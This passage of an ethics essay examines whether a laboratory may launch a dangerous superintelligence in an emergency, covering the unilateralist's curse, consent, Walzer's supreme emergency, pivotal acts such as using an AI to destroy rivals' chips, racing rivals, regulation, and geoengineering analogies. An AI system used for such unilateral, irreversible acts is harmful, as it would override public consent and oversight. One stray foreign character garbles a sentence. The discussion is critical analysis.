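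The same reasoning applies to a company head whose firm will fail unless its new system succeeds, or to a government that has mishandled a pandemic and faces an election. If Prorok's argument applies here too, the people most to blame for an emergency have the most to gain from a desperate remedy. The comparison with war fails if launching the AI might kill everyone, because the head of the laboratory would then die too, whereas a defeated president usually survives. It holds for lesser disasters, and for a leader who privately doubts that the AI could kill everyone.

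AI developers may go ahead even when they know about the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Häggström suggests that they carry on because they think someone else would build the technology anyway, they distrust their rivals, they believe their own staff can handle it, and the market rewards them. He admits that he is speculating about their motives. The Manhattan Project physicists likewise went ahead with the first nuclear test although their calculations left some doubt about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

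### The most optimistic actor decides

When any developer can launch a powerful AI alone, one developer's underestimate of a launch's value does not cancel out another's overestimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the decision then belongs in effect to whoever is most optimistic, so harmful acts happen too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

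Let V be the true value of a launch to the world, and suppose that V is −1, so launching does harm. Each actor's estimate of V includes a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each actor launches if its own estimate is above zero, which happens when its error is greater than 1. The probability of that is

p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ(1) is the probability that a normally distributed error is below 1. If N actors make independent errors, the probability that at least one of them launches is

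P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten actors, it is 82%.

| Actors able to launch | Chance that at least one does, if V = −1 | If V = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and the average estimate is correct. Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Probably only four governments knew its mechanism until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

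The curse applies fairly directly to AI developers, since it requires only that several of them can act, their estimates are uncertain and the act affects everyone. But real developers differ from the model in two ways. They read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are correlated. If half of the variance in each error is common to all ten developers, the chance of a harmful launch falls from 82% to about 54%. Developers also profit from a launch, which may make them too optimistic. If errors are independent but this optimism raises every estimate by half a standard deviation, the chance rises from 82% to more than 97%.

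One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the actors to pool their evidence and reasoning, although that takes time, may spread dangerous information and may still leave them in disagreement. Another is for each actor to correct its own estimate of the launch's value by asking what it would believe if it were the most optimistic of the group. Bidders at an auction can make a similar correction, since the winner has probably overvalued the prize. In one version of the model, where launches are as likely to be good as bad, a lone actor should launch at any estimate above zero, two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

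Their third remedy is for an actor to defer to others in what it does, even if it still disagrees. It could follow the law, accept a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, launch only if it thinks a majority would approve. In the example with ten actors and independent errors, the chance that at least six wrongly favour launching is about 0.2%. But a vote would not correct errors that everyone shares, and national laws help little when the most optimistic country can permit what the others forbid. A vote among those able to launch would also exclude anyone who never built the technology because they thought it was a bad idea.

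Deferring to the group can also block good acts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands when most colleagues saw no need, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The essay argues that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule against it would only slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders.

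These examples are less helpful to someone who wants to launch a superintelligence. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors could have stopped washing their hands, and Petrov used his judgement to avoid starting something irreversible. The essay acknowledges that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution. One commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Under that rule, a laboratory's dissenters could argue for a launch but not carry it out on their own.

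### When caution is the mistake

The curse also works in reverse. If a launch would be beneficial, with a value of +1, and any one of ten actors can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 82%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Giving more people a veto is therefore a poor general remedy for rash decisions.

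Fear of blame can cause the same error within a single institution. Suppose a regulator can approve an AI system for diagnosing disease that has a 95% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 5% chance of causing 1,000 deaths. Approval would save 9,450 lives on average. But if the system fails, newspapers can name the dead and the official who approved it, whereas if the official delays it, nobody can tell which patients it would have saved. Downs and Rocke, who analyze both overly passive and overly aggressive leaders, note that judging by results can make well-meaning leaders lose their jobs even when they made the best possible decision. Officials who have seen that happen have good reason to delay approval.

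The losses from delay could be large. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes forecasts that, with rapid AI progress, over a million fewer people would die from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and life expectancy would rise by ten years. An institution that counted only the harm it might cause by acting would leave out these possible benefits.

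Excessive caution is most likely when many bodies must agree, the victims of a mistake would be easy to identify, and the decision-makers gain little from success. These conditions fit the approval of a medical tool better than the launch of a superintelligence. AI companies gain much from success, and in most countries they do not yet need government approval for what they build. The institute's median expert gives only a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of any AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Fear of blame is also a weak deterrent to a launch that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive to hold those responsible to account.

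The first mistake can lead a society to make the second. If regulators delay for years limited AI tools that could detect outbreaks or design vaccines, a pandemic may arrive before the tools are in use. The laboratory with the dangerous system could then truthfully say that nothing safer was ready.

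## Who may take such a risk for everyone

A laboratory could estimate the odds correctly, have no safer option left, and still have no right to deploy the AI. Premise 5 is that the people who decide are entitled to take the risk on behalf of everyone. In surgery, that entitlement comes from the patient, who hears the risks and agrees to them. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient, but nobody can ask eight billion people for their consent, and some would certainly refuse.

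### Consent to a shared risk

Häggström notes that even the taxi driver who wants to jump the drawbridge asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked very few people, perhaps none, whether OpenAI could risk their lives by releasing its next model. But Häggström doubts that the medical rule of informed consent can apply to a project that affects everyone. He cites *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A patient's consent matters because the surgeon won't operate if she refuses. If everyone affected by a dam or a railway had the same right to refuse, a single objector could stop it, and societies could build almost nothing large. If objectors can't stop it, the project may still be justified, but Hansson thinks nobody should call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

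Giving each person a veto would also produce contradictory results. A healthy woman of 30 could veto the launch and a dying man could veto the delay, but one of the two has to happen.

In other work, Hansson suggested that people may expose someone to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. A launch would have difficulty passing this test, because it would have to improve each person's prospects, not just the average.

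Häggström proposes democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which the campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed, and he wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held. He thinks companies need this consent even if their plans succeed, since success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" and calls Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist.

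No institution can hold a global vote on whether to take such a risk. Elected governments could decide together on behalf of their citizens, but billions of people live under governments they did not choose. A majority can also wrong a minority. Most constitutions don't let 60% of voters put the other 40% in mortal danger for their own benefit, and it isn't obvious that a larger electorate would make this fair.

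### Who loses if the majority refuses

Refusing to take the risk also harms some people. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each person's life. Someone with 10 years left would have 15 on average after a launch, while someone with 60 years left would have only 40. The launch would benefit only people with less than 20 years left. They are a minority, so the launch would lose if everyone voted for their own survival. Many of the old and sick would then live shorter lives, on average, than if the AI had been launched.

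Bostrom does not discuss such a vote, but he argues that the best launch date is earlier if society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, since they generally gain most from an early launch. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people still have slightly fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. The young then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch would deprive them of a full life, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks this view is appealing largely because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure.

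Even so, most people think that creating a danger needs a stronger justification than failing to remove one. Launching the AI would expose a child to a new danger, while blocking the launch would leave an old man with a disease he already had. The old man has a strong claim to help, but not usually to help that might kill a stranger's child. This distinction excuses governments less, because they have a duty to care for the sick as well as to avoid harming the healthy. A government that refuses a launch therefore has more reason to pay for safer medical research.

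### Public opinion on superintelligence

Few Americans want companies to build superintelligence under present conditions. In a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute is not neutral, since it organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

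Other pollsters have found similar caution. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of 2,140 adults held this view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

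It is less clear whether Americans want a ban. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to a ban or no rules. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. One explanation is that many people will support whichever cautious policy a pollster describes to them.

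People also object to who is making the decision. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, and 60% favoured banning smarter-than-human AI (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 2025). When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a close second.

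None of these results concerns a launch during an emergency. The institute's respondents rated solving major social and scientific problems among the best reasons to develop advanced AI, and some might accept more risk during a deadly plague. The closest evidence is a Fox News poll that gave respondents a reason to hurry, which was to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters still preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

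Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. Ipsos, a polling company, has found much more enthusiasm for AI products in China and Indonesia than in the United States. A global vote might therefore be closer than the American figures suggest, although people who like AI products would not necessarily accept a risk of extinction.

### Supreme emergency

A defender of a launch could argue that consent is a rule for ordinary times. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of when a government may break a rule that it should otherwise never break. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of the gravest kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. This excludes an ordinary military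 defeat, as well as a terrible danger that may arrive in ten years.

Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. By late 1940, Germany had conquered most of western Europe, and Britain had no other means of striking back at it directly. Bombing by night was too inaccurate to hit factories reliably. A British study in 1941 found that, of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. The air force therefore aimed at whole cities. Walzer thinks this may have been defensible while a Nazi victory was a real and near prospect. He thinks the justification had lapsed by 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany, but most of the bombs fell after that. He also holds that leaders who kill innocent people in a real emergency remain guilty of it, even if they were right to do it.

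Some critics of the exception think that deliberately killing innocent people is always wrong, so no emergency can permit it. Others think that if a large enough disaster can outweigh the rule, a slightly smaller one should count for almost as much, so Walzer's threshold is arbitrary. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer favours states. If a state may kill civilians to survive, it is hard to explain why a persecuted minority or a revolutionary movement may not. Another problem is that the leaders who want to break the rule usually decide whether the emergency is real. Even in a real emergency, the remedy may not work, and bombers that missed by five miles did little to prevent a German victory.

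Climate change could be grave enough for some communities, such as island states that may lose their land, but a harm that builds over decades is seldom imminent in Walzer's sense. A sudden collapse of harvests in several regions at once might be both grave and imminent.

Ageing falls outside Walzer's exception because the exception protects communities, which outlive their members. This is so even though ageing kills far more people than any war and death is near for a woman of 90. One could reply that 170,000 deaths a day are no less bad for being normal. That is a good reason to spend much more on preventing them, but not to treat them as an emergency. If ageing justified suspending moral limits today, it would have justified suspending them on every day of human history, so the limits would never have applied.

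The case that best fits Walzer's conditions is a rival about to launch an AI that would probably kill everyone. The danger is grave enough, but it is hard to know whether it is imminent. Britain was already at war with Germany and could see which countries Germany had conquered, whereas a laboratory would often have to infer a rival's plans from rumours, job advertisements and published results.

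A launch is also harder to justify than the bombing because it could kill the people it was supposed to save. The bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people but could not have wiped out the country that ordered it. So even in a supreme emergency, a launch would be proportionate only if the danger also threatened a large share of humanity or the launch risk were very small.

Defenders could instead appeal to a less demanding standard. Morrow and Svoboda (2016), in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, distinguish acts that only a dire emergency might excuse from acts that would have no place in a just world but may be permissible in an unjust one, such as punishing a criminal. An act of the second kind still must not do harm out of proportion to the injustice it relieves, and it must be better than any politically feasible alternative. They count an alternative as feasible if its supporters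 would have a reasonable chance of achieving it with as much effort as the cause deserves, so a government can't dismiss emissions cuts as unrealistic if it has barely tried to make them. As a remedy for climate change, launching an AI that might kill everyone would probably fail both tests.

### The pivotal act

The most developed argument for acting without anyone's permission concerns the danger from AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study how to control advanced AI, made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Even if a careful laboratory built the first extremely capable AI and managed to control it, a less careful laboratory could build an uncontrolled one six months or a year later. Using an AI to improve public debate would not prevent that. Burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on, would prevent it for a time,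 but an AI able to do this would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe. Yudkowsky concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would prevent the danger and that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous itself.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch examines the argument for such acts. It starts from the premise that very capable AI could cause human extinction. If the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version, so the first group should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would say "the world" lets the other projects continue, since stopping them need not be one company's job. He rejects the conclusion because, he argues, a laboratory would probably have surprising new capabilities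 long before it could carry out a pivotal act. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

One commenter replied that defenders of pivotal acts have considered this possibility but are "much more pessimistic" about persuading global institutions, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another asked why a safe AI could not protect people in other ways, such as by producing vaccines, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. If it could, destroying other people's computers would not be a last resort.

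Critch's main objection is that intending to deploy an AI this way does harm before anyone acts on the intention. The laboratory would have to recruit people willing to sabotage or threaten other companies. Outside institutions would not want to work with it. Its staff would begin to distrust one another as the team grew and newcomers questioned the plan. People at rival companies would hear about the plan from former staff and hurry to build their own AI before anyone could shut them down. They might also fear for their physical safety. If the laboratory succeeded in building a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, to "finally make a difference" before competitors could defend themselves, and could launch the system before they had finished checking it.

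AI companies already race for money and prestige, so another motive might not speed them up much. But a company that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its research and keep inspectors out, which a company seeking only profit may not have. Critch's objection is therefore strongest where a treaty or outside regulator might otherwise have worked.

He thinks humanity should develop the means to shut down a runaway AI, but that AI laboratories should not be the ones planning to. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. One laboratory imposing this network on the world would be a pivotal act. If many states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it, they could reach the same result more gradually and with less alarm. He calls this a pivotal process,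 and does not promise that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had written about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". His objection is fair, since any lasting ban needs enforcement and enforcement can involve violence. But the two plans still aren't equivalent, because a laboratory acting in secret answers to nobody, while states that share control of the network can restrain one another and some of them answer to voters.

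Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, has responded to the objection that a small group should not have so much control over the future. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but argues that since there isn't one, the task of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He also thinks that such a group should end the immediate danger and then must leave decisions about how the future should go to a process that allows moral progress. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their values permanently.

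Soares expects that a group competent enough to control a superintelligence would probably also be willing to give up its power. That is the weakest part of his argument, because nobody outside the group could make it do so. The group might also find it hard to give up power. If it destroyed the world's AI chips, many governments would treat it as an enemy. To keep the danger from returning, it would have to stop factories from making more chips for years while defending itself against armies. At every stage, it could sincerely believe that it was too early to hand over power.

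Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares have since called on nations, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. A treaty would avoid much of the secrecy and distrust that worried Critch. But this proposal leaves open what a laboratory should do if governments refuse, which is the situation Soares had in mind.

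### When a careless rival is a reason to launch

Even developers who don't plan a pivotal act can claim that someone worse will launch first. This supports launching only if their own launch would make the rival's less likely or less dangerous.

Let c be the chance that a rival will launch and cause a catastrophe if the laboratory does nothing, and let k be the chance that the laboratory's own successful launch would prevent this. If only extinction counts, the formula used for a war or a plague also gives the highest launch risk the laboratory should accept, with c replacing the share of people who would die and k replacing the AI's chance of success.

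If the rival has a 50% chance of launching, and its AI would then have a 40% chance of killing everyone, the总 risk from the rival, c, is 20%. A laboratory whose AI would certainly stop the rival should accept a launch risk of up to 20%. If its AI had a 50% chance of stopping the rival, the limit would be about 11%, and at 10% it would be about 2.4%. If its launch would not affect the rival at all, the limit would be zero, because launching would only add to the danger.

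Releasing a powerful AI before a competitor does not by itself justify the risk. A company that releases its system a month earlier may gain customers, but unless it can block or contain the competitor's system, everyone faces the risks of both. If the competitor's AI turns out to be safe, people will get benefits such as new medicines anyway, so humanity loses little when the company comes second, even if the company itself loses a great deal.

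Every competitor can also make this claim. Suppose two laboratories each have a system with a 15% launch risk, and each believes that the other's system has a 40% risk and an even chance of being launched. If each also believes that its own AI would stop the other, both will decide to launch, because 15% is below the limit of 20% (half of 40%). If they launch at the same time and neither stops the other, the total risk from launching is about 28%, compared with 15% if only one launches and zero if neither does.

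The chance that the rival will launch can also change. The rival may be hurrying because it has heard the same claim about itself. A laboratory that publicly promises to wait as long as its rival does might reduce the danger without risking a launch, if each can check what the other is doing. If that fails, the laboratory can give its evidence to a government with the power to stop the rival.

The argument does support launching in a narrow case. The laboratory would need good evidence that the rival was about to launch a much more dangerous system, a realistic way to stop or contain that system, and some reason to think that an outsider who saw the same evidence would agree. There would also have to be no time for anyone else to intervene. A general belief that competitors are reckless might justify stronger security or more safety research, but not an irreversible launch.

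### Who can legally stop a launch

In late 2026, the decision to launch a powerful model belongs mostly to the company's directors, because no American agency has to approve the release. Shortly before the American midterm elections, Mousicos reported that President Trump's administration had largely backed away from regulating AI and that Congress had passed no federal AI law.

Some AI companies are set up so that a few people can stop a launch even if it would be profitable. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee would be able to halt releases. The few people who can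 stop a launch under these arrangements can also approve one, and the public has no vote.

The European Union has more formal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

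But a company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a faulty chatbot, but an order issued after an irreversible launch is useless. The law also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. A laboratory might launch an AI without selling it, by letting it run factories or train its own successor. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption would cover even dangerous internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

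Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release. Officials use these rules largely to control what chatbots tell people, so passing the assessment is weak evidence that a system will stay under human control.

Several American proposals would let the government block the launch of an AI model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a dangerous system before its release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets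 no binding federal safety standards. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Common Dreams found popular with voters, would go further and outlaw superintelligence. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

Prior approval suits an irreversible step better than fines or recalls. It would also mean that a laboratory hoping to stop a plague with a powerful AI had a regulator to ask. But the regulator could also approve the launch, and in an emergency a few officials in Washington might accept a risk on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia who had no part in choosing them. Voters could hold those officials to account more easily than they could a company's directors, unless the launch was so disastrous that no further election took place.

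## Solar geoengineering and the lesser-evil argument

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. A few governments could use it on everyone's behalf, as they could a powerful AI, and climate scientists and philosophers have argued about it for twenty years. Many people who want to study it concede that it is a bad option but say that a climate catastrophe would be worse. This is a lesser-evil argument, which justifies a bad act on the ground that the only alternative is worse. The desperate-measure argument for launching an AI has the same form.

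### What reflecting sunlight would do

The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or other particles at least ten kilometres up, where they would spread around the world and reflect a little sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Erbach (2026) notes that Mount Pinatubo threw out 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half. Cooling it by 1°C would take roughly that much sulphur dioxide and tens of billions of dollars every year.

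The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) finds robust evidence that a coordinated programme could lower the world's average temperature and reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Total rainfall would decrease more than if the same cooling came from lower greenhouse-gas levels. The climate of some regions could get worse, and scientists can't yet say which. If one country injected aerosols in only one hemisphere, it could shift the tropical rains that other countries depend on.

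The cooling also lasts only as long as the injections continue. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within one to three years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the injections stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would appear within a decade or two. If 1°C of masked warming returned over ten years, on top of the present warming of about 0.35°C a decade, the temperature would rise by about 1.35°C in that decade, nearly four times the present rate. If the aerosols had masked several degrees, the rebound would be even faster. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites an estimate by Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira that the planet could warm at up to 20 times its 2007 rate.

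Ecosystems and farmers have more trouble with fast warming than with slow warming. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, therefore assumes that the damage from stopping solar geoengineering grows faster than the warming it masked. If the damage grew with the square of the masked warming, masking 2°C instead of 1°C would make a sudden stop four times as harmful.

### The case for research

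Paul Crutzen, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, made the best-known case for studying this method. He had doubted such schemes until about 2004. According to *Should we flood the air with sulfur?* (Stafford, 2006), he said "desperation" at the lack of international action on emissions had driven him to explore them.

Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, described a dilemma about air pollution. Sulphate particles from burning fossil fuels contributed to more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, but they also offset part of global warming by reflecting sunlight. Cleaning the air would therefore save lives but increase warming. Because particles last far longer in the stratosphere than near the ground, injecting a few per cent of the sulphur that industry emitted into the stratosphere could replace the lost cooling. He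 estimated that this would cost $25–50 billion a year.

Crutzen thought that cutting greenhouse gases was by far the better solution, but that hoping for large enough cuts looked like "a pious wish". He proposed starting with computer models and, if the results were good, moving on to small tests in the atmosphere. He argued that governments should inject aerosols only if the benefits clearly outweighed the harms, and in particular if the climate was warming rapidly. He also said they should not use the possibility of injecting aerosols as an excuse for weak climate policy.

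Crutzen also wrote that governments could stop the injections at short notice and that the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. The aerosols would clear in that time, but the climate would not return to its earlier state if they had masked decades of emissions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner points out that the masked warming could be as large as the catastrophe the aerosols were meant to prevent, and would arrive faster. People could easily reverse such a step in its first years but might later be unable to because they had come to depend on it, as they might on an AI that ran their power grid.

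### Arming the future

In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, Gardiner (2010) reconstructs the case for geoengineering research as a nine-step argument he calls "Arm the Future."

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress on this in the past fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect them to do better soon.
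4. Unless they do, people may eventually have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably fifty or more years from now.
5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So people who have to choose should choose geoengineering.
8. They won't be able to choose it unless serious research begins soon.
9. So serious research should begin now.

The lesser-evil argument supports preparing a desperate measure but not carrying it out. The AI equivalent would be to build a dangerous superintelligence now and keep it in reserve, which is close to Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause before launching.

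Gardiner asks how likely this emergency is, whether it is the one that matters most, and whether people would have only two options. A laboratory that builds an AI in case of a plague faces similar questions. The plague may never come, or vaccines may stop it. Even then, the laboratory will still have the AI and investors who want a return on it, and it may look for another emergency to justify using the AI.

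Preparing for an emergency can also make it more likely. Gardiner notes that many people expect research on geoengineering to weaken efforts to cut emissions. He adds that large projects tend to get finished once started, because people want to justify what they have spent and the new institutions exist to promote them.

Preparing a remedy for a catastrophe may make the catastrophe more likely, and this matters more when the remedy is itself dangerous. Suppose that a catastrophe would do harm of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening, and that a prepared society could limit the harm to 40. Preparation then reduces the expected harm unless it raises the chance of the catastrophe to 25% or more. If the remedy is so dangerous that a catastrophe would still do an expected harm of 80, an increase from 10% to 12.5% cancels the benefit. People who prepare a very dangerous remedy therefore have to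 be much surer that they are not making the catastrophe more likely.

The evidence is inconclusive on whether geoengineering has weakened efforts to cut emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 were more than 25% higher than when Crutzen's essay appeared, according to SRM360's *Different Takes*, but they were already rising before then. Erbach reports that research on reflecting sunlight gets less than 0.1% of climate research funding, so it has probably not distracted many governments. The philosopher Christopher Freiman says countries might even cut emissions because they fear a neighbour's geoengineering, though he thinks the overall effect is unclear.

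With AI, preparation is more likely to backfire, because rivals may hurry when they learn of it, as Critch warned about pivotal acts.

### Other ways to prepare

Gardiner uses the example of a child drowning in a pond to show why an expected emergency is different from a present one. Someone who sees the child drowning should pull the child out without stopping to ask who left the gate open. But if nobody has fallen in yet, it makes more sense to build a wall around the pond. If people can still prevent an emergency, the fact that they would choose a lesser evil during it may be irrelevant to what they should do now.

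He suggests a huge public programme to make clean energy very cheap by 2030. Solar power has since become much cheaper, though not because of any single such programme. The present generation could also help a later one that faces a catastrophe anyway, by storing solar panels for rapid installation or setting up an international programme for refugees. The equivalent for a pandemic would be reserve vaccine factories, stocks of protective equipment and fast clinical trials. A government that pays for a superintelligence but neglects such measures has not shown that the AI is a last resort.

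Defenders of geoengineering can reply that politics blocks the other options. Gardiner asks why anyone so pessimistic about politics should expect modest, careful research on geoengineering to fare better. The same question applies to AI, since a careful launch would also need governments to cooperate, resist pressure from companies and act on bad test results. But his objection is weaker against a laboratory that needs no government's help. Such a laboratory may find it easier to launch an AI than to persuade a parliament to pay for vaccine factories. This explains the appeal of a launch but does not make it safer.

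### What people owe for an emergency they caused

If geoengineering ever becomes necessary, the people who have to choose it will mostly be descendants of those who made it necessary. Gardiner objects to the word "we" in the argument because it hides this. Someone who puts others in a terrible position usually owes them more than an evil way out. The present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, or might have to try risky geoengineering on itself to spare them the catastrophe. It would owe even more if it had neglected safer policies because it expected its successors to use geoengineering.

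Gardiner also argues that a forced choice can damage the people who make it. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children to save. She may have chosen as well as anyone could, but the decision still ruins her life. Gardiner calls such acts "marring evils", which may be justified but leave a lasting stain. If he is right, putting people in such a position is a serious wrong, even if they choose correctly.

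These points apply best to AI when the people who want to deploy it also helped to cause the emergency. Suppose a company's system has helped terrorists to design a virus, and the company offers a stronger system to counter it. Using the stronger system might still be the best option. But the company should not profit from its use or decide alone whether the risk is worth taking, and it should pay for the harm it has done. The points apply less well to a laboratory that campaigned for years for better pandemic defences, because it did not cause the lack of them.

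Another reason Gardiner is suspicious of emergencies is that they excuse people from ordinary moral rules. Anyone who finds those rules inconvenient has a motive to see an emergency, and rich countries that want to keep burning fossil fuels have a strong one. He illustrates the danger with an argument of the same form. Climate change may lead to chaos in which a family might have to fight to survive. Fighting would be better than starving, so the parents should build a fortified camp now, take the children out of school and train them for combat. Most people would think these parents were avoiding their responsibility to help prevent the chaos.

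As with Schmidt's stake in AI companies, a suspicious motive is a reason to get a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain, but it does not make the argument wrong.

### When the desperate ask for help

The argument sounds better when the people in danger make it themselves. In the abstract of *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* (2013), Gardiner quotes an American technology billionaire who imagined the Maldives, a low-lying island country, deciding to cool the planet to survive, and asked, "Would you blame them?" The suggestion is that nobody could refuse such a country, and that richer countries should respect its decision or even carry it out.

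Gardiner thinks this leaves out two questions. One is what conditions would justify geoengineering, including who would govern it, how it would protect individuals, and who would compensate the people it harmed. The other is how the country became desperate. If rich countries' emissions had pushed the Maldives to accept domination by those same countries, he would call the result "morally horrifying". The country's request would be a reason to stop making others desperate, not simply a reason to grant it.

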